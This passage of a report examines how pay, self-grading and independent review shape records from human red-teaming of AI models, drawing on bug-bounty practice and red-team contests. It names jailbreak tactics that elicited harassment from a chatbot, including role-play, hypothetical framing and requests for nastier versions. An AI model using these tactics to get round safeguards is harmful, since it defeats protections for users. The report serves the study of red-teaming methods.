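Nibbler's entrants had something to gain, but exaggeration was a poor way to get it. Sexual images, which raters usually accepted, were a better way to earn points than stereotypes, which raters almost always rejected. However, the creativity score rewarded entrants for covering more kinds of failure, so some may have stretched the stereotype label to add variety. Others may have submitted doubtful images because rejection carried no penalty. Such submissions could explain a good part of the 29% that raters called safe, but they do not explain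 why raters rejected stereotypes so much more often than sexual images.

None of this shows that a success bonus would be harmless. In all these exercises, either the attacker's own grade earned no extra money or somebody else's grade decided the reward. None tested the arrangement most likely to inflate grades, in which attackers earn a bonus based on their own grading.

### Did the graders honestly see things differently?

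Quaye and colleagues favour this explanation for the stereotype labels. They suggest that people's judgements of stereotypes depend heavily on their backgrounds and lived experience, and note that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the entrants.

A follow-up study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), tested how much raters' backgrounds matter. It collected at least 20 ratings for each of 1,000 pairs from a later, larger version of the Nibbler dataset. The 637 raters were spread evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They had not made the attacks and earned a fixed $22.50, yet their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rastogi and colleagues chose pairs that had divided the earlier graders, so agreement on ordinary submissions would probably be higher. Still, the result shows that people with no stake can disagree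 a great deal about the same image.

Demographic differences accounted for only a small part of this. If one woman and one man rated the same kind of image for harm to themselves, the woman's rating would be higher about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The largest gap between ethnic groups was between Black and White raters, at 57%. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, these figures fell to 52% and 53%.

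*STAR* (2024) made a similar comparison for chatbot conversations, between graders who belonged to the group under attack and graders who didn't. Members of the group saw a broken rule in 45% of conversations and outsiders in 38%. For hate speech the figures were 50% and 40%. For stereotypes they were only 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. If lived experience were the main reason for Nibbler's stereotype gap, these graders should have differed much more on stereotypes.

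Differences of this size cannot explain a drop from 407 stereotypes to three. A difference in rules is a more likely explanation. The contest deliberately kept its categories broad and let entrants use their own judgement, whereas the raters had professional training in safety policy. A trained rater might reserve the stereotype label for blatant cases, while an entrant might apply it to anything that relied on a cliché. Consistent with this explanation, Rastogi and colleagues found that their diverse raters' judgements also differed considerably from those of raters trained in policy.

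The other 404 stereotype claims are therefore not necessarily false, since both sides may have applied a reasonable reading of a loose rule. Wan and colleagues were similarly cautious about their own human labels, which they treated as "one explicit reference rather than as ground truth".

In a Korean study of university stereotypes, Kim and colleagues found that participants who were more sensitive to bias reported more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49 across 20 people). Participants' pay was fixed, so money does not explain the correlation. It is hard to tell whether the more sensitive participants wrote better attacks or accepted weaker evidence that an attack had worked.

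### Did the second grader lack context?

An attacker knows things that the transcript or image may not show. In Nibbler, the entrant saw up to 12 images for each prompt, but the raters judged one submitted image at a time. This hardly matters for nudity, which a single image can show, but a stereotype is often a pattern across many images. If a prompt asks for a typical person from Somalia and all 12 images show poverty, the entrant can see the pattern, but a rater shown one of them may see only an ordinary picture of a poor man. The words most closely associated with the bias label included "typical", "poor" and "Somali", so some submissions may well have been of this kind.

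This could explain why raters confirmed so many sexual images and so few stereotypes, even if nobody exaggerated. It is still a guess, because nobody showed the raters the full set of 12. The follow-up by Rastogi and colleagues doesn't test it either, since their raters also judged single images.

Annotators can also lack cultural or factual knowledge. Some Nibbler prompts used phrases that sound harmless unless the reader knows their meaning in a particular culture. In the NIST pilot, annotators reached the question of whether a rule was broken in 741 cases and answered "unable to determine" in 111 of them (15%). Someone who has never watched a series may struggle to judge whether a plot detail spoils it.

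Giving the second grader more context would not always help, because both the grader and the attacker may lack the knowledge needed to judge the answer. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers could judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. If an attacker and three reviewers knew no chemistry, they could all mistake a useless recipe for a dangerous one, and their kappa would be high even though their grades were wrong.

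Kim and colleagues' method could be used to test whether independent graders lack context. Their participants wrote down why they considered each attack successful and marked the passage that led them to that judgment. An organiser could ask independent graders to judge each transcript first without such notes and then with them. If many verdicts changed, the graders had probably lacked context at first, although some might have found the attacker persuasive.

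Existing data can partly distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic's unpublished reviewer ratings would show whether attackers graded more generously than strangers did on the same transcripts, in an exercise where nobody earned a bonus. Nibbler's public data includes the submitter's and raters' labels for each pair, so researchers could compare them pair by pair instead of by category totals, and check whether a few entrants made most of the rejected claims. Neither dataset can isolate the effect of money, because the reward for success, if any, was the same for everyone in each exercise.

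## How does the pay scheme change what red-teamers look for?

Pay can distort a red-teaming record even if every attacker grades honestly, because it affects how hard attackers work and which failures they look for. A grader who reads the transcripts afterwards cannot find failures that nobody tried to elicit.

### Pay and effort on ordinary online tasks

Most experiments on this question have used simple tasks on Mechanical Turk, not red teaming. In two of them, published in 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers who were paid more did more work but not better work. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. The form of payment made more difference. Paying workers for finishing a set amount of work (a quota) produced better results for less money than a comparable scheme that paid them for each item (a piece rate).

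Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes, including four with performance bonuses, and found that quality hardly varied. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) suggested that the bonus was too small to matter, at three cents on top of a 30-cent payment. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) also reported that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort, but even its smallest bonus was four times the one-cent base payment, so it may have been enough to get everyone's best effort.

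Ho and colleagues' own experiments fit both results. They paid workers 50 cents to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. Some workers were offered a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers offered no bonus. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect. Giving workers the extra dollar regardless of performance improved the work about as much, contrary to Mason and Watts's finding, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

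Ho and colleagues found that a $1 bonus made no clear difference when workers transcribed recordings of heavily accented speech, although average accuracy was only about 75%. Workers who spent longer on the recordings did no better, whereas those who spent longer proofreading found more errors. The researchers concluded that performance pay probably works only where extra effort improves the result. They suggested that employers first run a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether people who spend longer do better work.

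Red-team organisers could run the same pilot, but they would need independent graders. If red-teamers graded their own attacks, the pilot might show only that people who spend longer on an attack think better of it.

Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers treat even fixed pay as conditional. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which denies the worker payment and damages their approval rating. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single error, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Some of Anthropic's workers in 2022 may also have feared that the company would reject a set of five failed attacks. If so, they had a financial reason to report success even though Anthropic offered no bonus for it.

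### What each kind of pay rewards

The table lists five pay schemes, what each rewards an attacker for, and the easiest way to earn money under each. The last column is mostly a prediction from the incentives.

| Basis of pay | What it rewards | Cheapest way to earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour | Time spent | Work slowly and avoid difficult attacks |
| Task | Finished conversations | Reuse a template |
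| Success | Accepted violations | Repeat one attack that works |
| Severity | The worst output | Push one known failure to an extreme |
| Novelty | Difference from earlier finds | Change the topic but not the method |

Some of Anthropic's workers, who were paid by the task, reused insult templates, which Ganguli and colleagues attributed to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. A template that cut the time for a set of conversations from half an hour to ten minutes would have tripled a worker's hourly earnings, to between $45 and $57. The Upwork participants were paid by the hour and had no such reason to hurry, but Ganguli and colleagues did not report whether this group used fewer templates.

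Ganguli and colleagues did not count the template attacks, so the effect of these attacks on the dataset is uncertain. Their main comparisons between models held up when they controlled for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. The limited range of attacks is a bigger concern. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the published dataset contained no attacks of this kind and none that asked for harmful computer code. Workers paid by the task had no reason to look for new kinds of failure, which may explain these gaps, but staff may also have known the models better, and the instructions did not mention code.

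Pay per success can discourage exploration even more strongly. Suppose each success pays $2. A familiar attack takes two minutes and works half the time, so it earns $30 an hour. A new idea takes ten minutes to try and works one time in ten, so it earns $1.20 an hour. An attacker who cares only about money will repeat the familiar attack unless a new kind of failure pays at least 25 times as much.

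Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, written by the organisers of a public red-teaming event, notes that a system that behaves properly 99% of the time will fail about once in 100 guesses. An attacker who is paid a bonus for success can profit from such a failure without learning what caused it.

Severity pay gives attackers a reason to keep going after a mild success. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost used a version of it in *Beat the Machine*, asking online workers to find web pages that a classifier would mislabel. The reward grew with the size of the error, so workers earned most when the classifier was confident and wrong. Other people, not the worker, checked what each page contained. Workers found more errors than conventional testing did, especially errors the classifier made with high confidence, and these errors often fell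 into coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely. The study compared this method with other ways of finding errors, so it does not show how much the reward contributed.

### Paying for novelty

The best evidence on pay in red teaming itself comes from two experiments in 2025. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), economists at the German research institute ZEW, described them in an unfinished draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. The finished analysis, a chapter of Walter's (2026) dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, is noticeably less favourable to novelty pay than the draft.

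The researchers recruited 521 people in April and 554 in July through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model with weak safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. An OpenAI moderation program scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. Participants saw each score immediately and could change tactics.

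A second program scored novelty, also from 0 to 1. It converted each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far the reply was from the most similar earlier reply from anyone in the same group. The comparison excluded earlier replies from the current chat, so participants could refine an attack without lowering their novelty score.

The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. One group earned a bonus for harassment alone. The other earned a bonus for harassment multiplied by novelty, and only this group saw novelty scores. In each chat, only the reply that paid best counted:

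Bonus for harassment = B × h

Bonus for harassment and novelty = B × h × n

Here B is a fixed sum, h is the harassment score and n is the novelty score. In April, n ran from 0 to 1, so the novelty group could earn no more than the other group for an equally harassing reply. In July, the researchers rescaled n to run from 1 to 2, so the novelty group earned at least as much as the other group for such a reply. If novelty pay had the same effect both times, lower earnings probably wouldn't explain it.

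Because a program set every score, nobody could earn more by exaggerating a success. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of pay on the attacks from its effect on self-grades. Participants could still learn to tailor their attacks to the program's scoring, though. The researchers used the same scores to measure the results, so any reply the program wrongly scored as a success would also have counted as one in the data.

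The table shows averages for the reply with the highest combined score (harassment times novelty) in each chat. All novelty figures are on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Experiment | Measure | Paid for harassment | Paid for harassment and novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 |
| April | Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 |
| April | Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 |
| July | Harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 |
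| July | Novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| July | Combined score | 0.097 | 0.079 |

Novelty pay reduced harassment by 28% in April and 22% in July, and it did not clearly increase novelty in either experiment. The combined score fell by about a fifth, although the researchers had predicted it would rise.

The evidence is stronger for the fall in harassment than for the fall in the combined score. If pay had no effect, a difference in harassment this large would appear by chance about 0.5% of the time in April and 1.6% in July. For the combined score, the figures are 5% and 7.4%. Either combined result alone would be borderline, but the score fell in both experiments, which strengthens the evidence.

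Participants in the novelty group may have tried less hard in April, when they sent 8.5 messages per chat and the other group sent 9.3. In July, the two groups sent almost the same number, and harassment still fell. Walter argues that participants struggled to pursue two goals at once. Walter's evidence is that the same tactics tended to work less well for the novelty group. In April, for example, chats in which participants framed requests as hypothetical questions had an average harassment score of 0.24 in the novelty group and 0.34 in the other.

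That explanation is plausible, but nobody measured how demanding participants found the task. The novelty group also had an extra score to watch, which may have distracted them whether or not it affected their pay. A third group that saw novelty scores but earned nothing for them would help separate the effect of the pay from the effect of seeing the score.

The July rescaling raised pay, but it also made the reward for exploring much weaker. In April, a reply identical to an earlier one earned nothing, but in July it still earned half as much as an equally harassing reply with the highest possible novelty. Raising the original novelty score from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the bonus by 33% in April but only about 8% in July, when the same change took the multiplier from 1.3 to 1.4. The July results make low pay a less likely explanation for the fall in harassment, but they provide little evidence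 about how well-paid attackers would respond to a strong novelty incentive.

### Did novelty pay widen the search?

In the finished chapter by Rehse and colleagues, participants' messages were slightly more varied with novelty pay. The average distance from the centre of each group's messages rose by only 0.3% in April and less than 0.2% in July, and the chatbot's best-scoring replies were not clearly more novel. The draft had made a stronger claim, that novelty pay pushed the search into new areas.

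Novelty pay looks better when only clearly harassing replies are counted, meaning those that scored at least 0.5 for harassment. Among these, the novelty group's replies were about 5% more novel in April and 4% more novel in July. Walter recommends rewarding novelty only above a minimum level of harm, so that attackers cannot fill the record with unusual but harmless text.

A minimum makes sense, but this comparison is weak evidence that it would work. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but not after the researchers dropped every reply below 0.5. If novelty pay made less skilled participants fail more often, more of their replies would be dropped, and the replies left in that group would come from more skilled participants on average. An experiment that included the minimum in the pay rule from the start would avoid this problem.

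Most participants relied on direct attacks, whichever bonus they could earn. An AI model labelled 37% to 48% of chats as containing hate speech and 36% to 41% as containing insults. In April, the average harassment score for the three most common tactics ranged from about 0.19 to 0.35. Role-play, which was missing from Anthropic's dataset, was among the more effective tactics here, with chats that used it averaging 0.52 under harassment pay and 0.44 under novelty pay.

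Requests for more examples or nastier versions scored highest, at 0.55 to 0.58. People may ask for a nastier version mainly after the chatbot has started to cooperate, so these requests aren't necessarily the best tactic. Walter still has a good case for training attackers, since neither kind of bonus led most participants to the tactics that seemed to work.

Skill may also limit what any bonus can achieve. The top-earning half of participants produced nearly all of the combined score. This is partly circular, because their earnings depended on the same harassment scores, and some people would have come out ahead by luck alone. But if many participants lacked the skill to elicit harassment, red teaming may be more like transcribing difficult speech than proofreading, and paying them more would not help much.

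### Did novelty pay save money?

The draft and the finished chapter also differ on cost-efficiency. Rehse and colleagues first reported that novelty pay was more efficient in April, because that group produced a higher combined score per unit of bonus money. Walter later called this an artefact of the pay formula, and the averages support that explanation.

In April, the novelty group's bonus was its combined score multiplied by B, so each B of bonus money bought 1 point of combined score however well participants did. The other group earned a bonus for harassment alone. Its combined score of 0.092 cost at least 0.222 × B, so each B bought at most 0.41 points. Novelty pay therefore looked more than twice as efficient, even though it produced worse results.

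The July formula reversed the advantage. The novelty group's bonus now averaged at least 0.266 × B, the sum of its harassment and combined scores. The group therefore produced at most about 0.30 points for each B, compared with at most 0.40 for the other group. These limits are rough because the reply that earned the bonus did not always have the highest combined score.

Both comparisons also leave out the fixed payment that every participant received. An organiser estimating the cost of finding varied failures would have to include that payment and the cost of checking the results.

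### Pay and self-grading together

No published experiment appears to have varied both red-teamers' pay and whether they graded themselves. In the ZEW experiments, pay varied but a program always did the grading. Both groups also earned more for more harassing replies, so the results do not show what hourly pay would have done. Anthropic's workers graded themselves, but none could earn a success bonus.

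Comparing separate exercises cannot show how pay changes what red-teamers look for, because the exercises also differ in their models, participants and rules. Researchers also tend to say little about why they chose a particular payment. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of online workers making decisions with AI and found that most gave no reason for the amount they paid.

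The closest experiment comes from outside red teaming. *The Creativity Contest* varied the number of prizes for new ideas and whether peers or managers judged the entries. Splitting the same prize money into more prizes led each person to submit more ideas, but the ideas were less novel. People also submitted more ideas when peers judged them than when managers did, but those ideas were less useful and less creative. People therefore changed what they submitted in response to who judged it as well as how the money was split, though peer judging differs from grading one's own work.

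Self-grading gives attackers another way to respond to a difficult target. When participants in the ZEW experiments failed to elicit harassment, they got a low score. If they had graded themselves, some might have lowered their standard for harassment or counted a reworded attack as new. Novelty pay could then lead to fewer real violations and more false claims, leaving the reported attack success rate almost unchanged.

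## How do software bug bounties keep finders from judging their own finds?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a company's software. It pays for each success, but the finder does not decide what counts as one. Companies have run bounties for well over a decade, so there is much more evidence about them than about the newer bounties for AI misbehaviour. The evidence below all comes from software security, and only some of it applies to red teaming.

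### From report to payment

Suppose a finder notices that changing one number in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. The finder reports the flaw and supplies evidence. In *Achieve success with your vulnerability report*, for example, Salesforce asks for steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting material such as screenshots, and a summary of the harm to the business.

Someone other than the finder then tries to reproduce the flaw. The software company GitLab uses HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies. HackerOne's staff validate a report first, and GitLab's own team then reviews that validation, according to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, investigate reports themselves. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, asks reporters for a script that triggers the flaw, since the maintainers must otherwise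 write one. The maintainers now assess minor reports in public so that anyone can challenge the verdict, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

Reviewers also check whether someone else has already reported the flaw. Only the first valid report earns the bounty, as Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) note in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30% to 40% of submissions. The rule favours speed over care, because a finder who spends a day confirming that a flaw is real may lose the bounty to someone who didn't check. It also discourages detailed reports, according to *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020), since a better second report may earn no money.

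Bug bounty finders come closest to grading their own finds when they propose a severity rating. According to HackerOne's *Severity*, they can do this when they submit, using either their own judgement or a standard calculator called CVSS. Companies tie bounty ranges to severity, so finders have a reason to propose a high rating. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. In a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, he said reporters label everything critical because they hope for a reward. The curl team could quickly rate more than 90% of recent submissions below "high", the second most severe of its four levels.

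The company running the bounty sets the final rating and the payment. As Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Google publishes a maximum reward for each kind of flaw, but its own reviewers decide the sum. The reviewers adjust it for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. A finder who disagrees can dispute the decision or, on some platforms, ask for mediation.

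The finder never makes the final decision, but still chooses what to submit, describes the harm and suggests the first rating. A reviewer who has just read the finder's suggestion of "critical" may choose a higher rating than one who hasn't. A company could measure this effect by hiding the finder's rating from half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' ratings.

### How many reports fail, and what platforms did about it

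Like the Nibbler contest, a basic bounty program checks every claim but doesn't penalize false ones, so finders have good reason to report anything that might be a flaw.

Many finders seem to have submitted invalid reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites a figure of 34.5% of reports to public programmes on the platform Bugcrowd being invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform began to tackle the problem in 2015. These figures include spam, reports outside a programme's scope, and problems that did not exist or did not affect security, so they do not measure how often finders lied. Some finders forwarded the output of automated scanners, which raise many false alarms.

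HackerOne uses a reputation score to penalise finders for bad reports. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a finder starts with 100 points, gains 7 for an accepted report, and loses 5 for one that the company closes as not applicable or 10 for spam. A low score limits how many reports the finder can submit, and a high one can bring invitations to private programmes.

On these points alone, a finder would gain on average from any report with more than a 42% chance of acceptance, assuming that the company closed all rejected reports as not applicable. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, which lowers that threshold to between 8% and 23%. The penalty therefore deters reports with almost no chance of acceptance much more than it deters guesses that might be accepted. Finders also lose no points for reports that they withdraw or that the company closes as "informative".

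In 2016, HackerOne let companies set a minimum "signal", a score for the quality of a finder's past reports. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* put the share of invalid reports at that point at 28% and traced half of them to 10% of finders. Laszka and colleagues credit the minimum signal and limits on submissions with cutting the invalid share to about 25%. But according to HackerOne's announcement, earlier measures had already roughly halved the problem, and the minimum was meant to reduce the remaining 28%. Reputation scores may deserve more of the credit, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

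Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, finders below a company's minimum score get three trial reports to use across all programmes that set a minimum. After the third they must wait 90 days, unless a company accepts one of their reports sooner. The software project Node.js adopted a minimum of 1.0, on a scale from −1 to 7, after it received more than 30 reports in a month.

Charging finders to submit reports would penalize them more directly. Laszka and colleagues mention an early proposal to make finders pay for processing their reports, but say nobody adopted it because it would have put off too many people. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl for the same reason, and because international payments and refunds would create more work.

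### Why finders skip the checking

Laszka and colleagues built a model to compare these policies. A finder spends t hours looking for flaws and v hours checking whether they are real. The search turns up D(t) possible flaws, and a share Φ of them are real. If the company pays a bounty b for each real flaw and the finder's time is worth W per hour, the finder's net gain is:

bΦD(t) − W(t + v)

Time spent checking, v, only lowers the finder's payoff. The finder earns the same bounties whether or not they filter out false alarms, so their best choice is to check nothing and submit everything, which leaves the company to process it all.

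In the paper's main example, one in five possible flaws is real, and processing a report costs the company a tenth of what a real flaw is worth to it. Even at the best bounty for the company, it spends almost twice as much processing invalid reports as it does on bounties.

Laszka and colleagues then tried three remedies. The company could accept reports only from finders with a good enough record, limit the number of reports per finder, or deduct money for each invalid report. They called the deduction a "validation reward" because it gives finders a financial reason to check their reports. The table shows how much each remedy could improve the company's net benefit when all finders are equally good at checking and when some are worse at it.

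| Remedy | Equally good finders | Mixed finders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

Of the three, the deduction works best when finders differ, because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile, whereas a minimum accuracy holds everyone to one standard. A limit on reports that is even slightly too strict suppresses good reports as well as bad ones. Any of the three can drive finders away if bounties are too low.

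These percentages come from invented numbers. The model also assumes that finders submit every flaw they have not checked, so it cannot show them keeping quiet about doubtful ones, which was the main drawback of penalties in the earlier model. It also assumes that the company always recognises and pays for valid reports. Red-team organisers should be especially wary of that last assumption, because a deduction for each rejected claim is fair only if the rejections are correct.

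### When Google tripled its top reward

Wang and colleagues studied the effect of a larger success bonus when someone other than the finder judges the results. In July 2024, Google's main bounty programme raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the least sensitive products unchanged. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting in July, using 957 confirmed flaws from 487 people.

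Confirmed flaws rose from about 35 a month to 48, although the evidence that the new rewards caused this overall rise is inconclusive. The most valuable finds increased much more sharply. The study's percentages imply that flaws in the most sensitive products rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Neither kind of find clearly increased in two other Google programmes, which had not changed their rewards.

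The number of new finders stayed about the same, but a few newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced finders shifted to more valuable targets. Higher pay therefore seems to have changed what skilled people looked for. Similarly, Ho and colleagues' $1 bonus helped only where extra effort could improve the work.

The top category contained only about 20 flaws after the change, so its growth rate is uncertain. The reviewers who judged report quality also knew about the new rewards, which may have affected their standards. This is less of a problem for the top category, because whether a flaw belongs there depends on the product involved.

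The study has a larger gap on self-grading. Wang and colleagues counted only flaws that Google had confirmed, after removing duplicates, so they cannot say whether higher rewards also brought more false claims. Google could find out by comparing how many reports it rejected before and after July 2024.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Writing even a bad report used to take some effort, which kept down the number of false claims, but AI has removed much of that effort. The curl bounty, which began in 2019, paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At that rate, a report with a 1% chance of success is worth $11.50 on average, which is easily enough to justify a few minutes with a chatbot, though not an afternoon of writing.

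Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) reports that the share of submissions the curl team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop". About three-quarters were therefore neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, though he suspected that AI had helped produce many of those too. Some people who sent bad reports probably believed them. Ross McKerchar, Sophos's security chief, said that AI agents sometimes misled even experienced researchers, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

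Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the slop had gone and the share of reports confirmed had returned to about 15% or 16%. *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026) attributes the change to the end of payment. Stenberg, posting as bagder, instead attributed it to reporters' AI tools, which could now find real flaws: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

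Two other facts suggest that money was only part of the reason. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties during the year before curl stopped, but their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly. Curl's numbers also rose again after it stopped paying, and by May it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. Some finders evidently want credit or a published vulnerability to their name, so they still have a reason to claim success without a bonus.

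Submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share describing real vulnerabilities held at 25%. Reviewers therefore had 76% more valid reports to read and 76% more invalid ones. These figures don't support the conclusion in *AI bug bounty in 2026* that the increase was almost entirely noise.

Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor. According to heise online, Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments but still credits finders, and now accepts only reports they have verified by hand. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, because invalid AI-written reports had overwhelmed its reviewers.

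### When the company that pays also judges

When finders don't judge their own reports, the company that would pay the bounty usually does. It can avoid paying by rejecting a report, or pay less by lowering the severity. It can also fix the flaw and still refuse to pay, saying that someone else reported it first. The finder may be unable to check this, because HackerOne no longer lets outside researchers see the original report.

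A company that cheats finders risks having them take their next discovery elsewhere. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* cites this risk to persuade companies to treat finders fairly. But the risk deters companies only if finders learn which ones are unfair, and a single finder rarely sees more than their own cases.

Finders can appeal a company's decisions through mediation. Under HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, a finder can challenge a severity rating, a bounty or a decision that a report was a duplicate. HackerOne first asks the company to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, its mediators review the case, contact both sides and can recommend a different outcome. HackerOne can also compensate the finder from its own fund, even if the company never admits a mistake.

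On HackerOne, only finders with a signal score above zero can ask for mediation. This keeps out people who send junk reports, but it may also shut out someone whose score is low because companies wrongly rejected their reports. The mediator is not fully independent, because the companies are HackerOne's customers. Intigriti, a rival platform, puts more pressure on companies and may suspend any programme that loses more than five mediation cases in a year.

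It is hard to tell how well these measures work. In *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702*, HackerOne acknowledged it needed to be more open about mediation's success rate. Without figures on how often mediators side with finders, outsiders cannot estimate how often companies reject valid reports, and even those figures would exclude finders who never appealed.

Judges can have a stake in rejecting reports even if they don't have to pay for them. Each vulnerability that curl's maintainers confirm requires a public advisory and sets off updates around the world. The maintainers were already exhausted by the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg wrote that he aimed to reject more reports of flaws that hurt no users. That may well be the right policy, but it also reduces the maintainers' own workload.

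Finders can challenge curl's verdict before an outside body. In February 2026, one of them took a rejected report to MITRE, which helps run the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE asked the curl project for its reasons three times, then sided with the project in June. MITRE's role was close to that of an adjudicator in the sense used here, because it had neither found the flaw nor written the software, but more than four months is a long time to wait for a verdict on one minor bug.

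### What reproducing a flaw can settle

Bounty programmes can have an independent reviewer judge each report because the reviewer can usually reproduce the attack. If changing the number in a web address brings up another customer's invoice, the reviewer can make the same change and see the invoice, so the judgement depends little on the finder's honesty.

Reproducing a flaw does not settle whether it is serious enough to count as a vulnerability. In November 2026, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a means of reproducing it. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. In those 36 cases, the finder and the maintainers agreed that something was broken but disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. The maintainers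 had recently raised their standard, so they might have confirmed more a year earlier.

Disputes over harmful text are mostly of this second kind. Resending the prompt shows only how often the chatbot gives such an answer, and reviewers have no script that can decide whether the answer breaks the rule.

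## How do red-team contests and contractors decide what counts?

Some red-team organisers choose rules simple enough for a script to check whether an attack worked. Others send the attacker's claim to human or AI graders. Each of the five exercises compared below used one or both methods.

Two of the five hired their attackers. In 2024 Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, had experienced testers attack four defended chatbots (Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to attack a small model with and without extra protection (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, *IH-Challenge*, 2026).

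The other three were public contests with prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest. The third contest tested defences for AI agents, and its organisers published their results in October 2025.

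| Exercise | What earns extra money | Who grades | What the grader goes by | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale AI, 2024 | No bonus described | The attacker, then a reviewer, then an AI model | Written criteria | None described, but a rejection led to a new attempt by someone else |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A share of a pot for each success | Almost certainly a program | A fixed rule for each task | None described |
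| Gray Swan, 2025 | Number of different successes, and being first | A panel of AI judges | Published criteria for each behaviour | To UK and US government experts |
| Agent defences, 2025 | Short successful attacks | A program | Whether the agent did set tasks | To human judges |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Prizes from a $40,000 pool | A program and an AI judge | The agent's actions and reply, without the attacker's text | None described |

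### Scale AI's three checks

Scale AI's attackers tried to get each chatbot to fulfil 240 harmful requests. An attacker had up to 30 minutes per request and then rated their own attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second attacker tried the same request from scratch without seeing the first attempt.

Only attempts rated fully successful went to a human reviewer. If the reviewer rejected one, a third attacker tried the request, and a second reviewer checked any success that attacker claimed. An attack approved by a reviewer counted only if OpenAI's GPT-4o also judged it successful. GPT-4o accepted between 88% and 94% of these attacks, depending on the chatbot. Li and colleagues therefore treat their success rates, which ranged from 52% to 88%, as conservative.

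Each success reportedly needed approval from two human reviewers. No attempt was sent to more than one reviewer, so the attacker must have counted as the other.

The process is good at removing false claims, but attackers who overrate their results could still raise the success rate. A rating of "failed" apparently ended work on a request, whereas a false claim of full success led to a rejection and then a fresh attempt. Suppose the first attacker fails on 100 requests, and a new attacker would succeed on 30% of them. If the first attacker honestly rates all 100 as failed, the exercise records no successes. If they overrate 20, the reviewer rejects all 20, and the new attacker finds about six real violations that the exercise would have missed had the ratings been honest.

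The process could not correct errors in the other direction, because no reviewer read the attempts that attackers had rated as failed.

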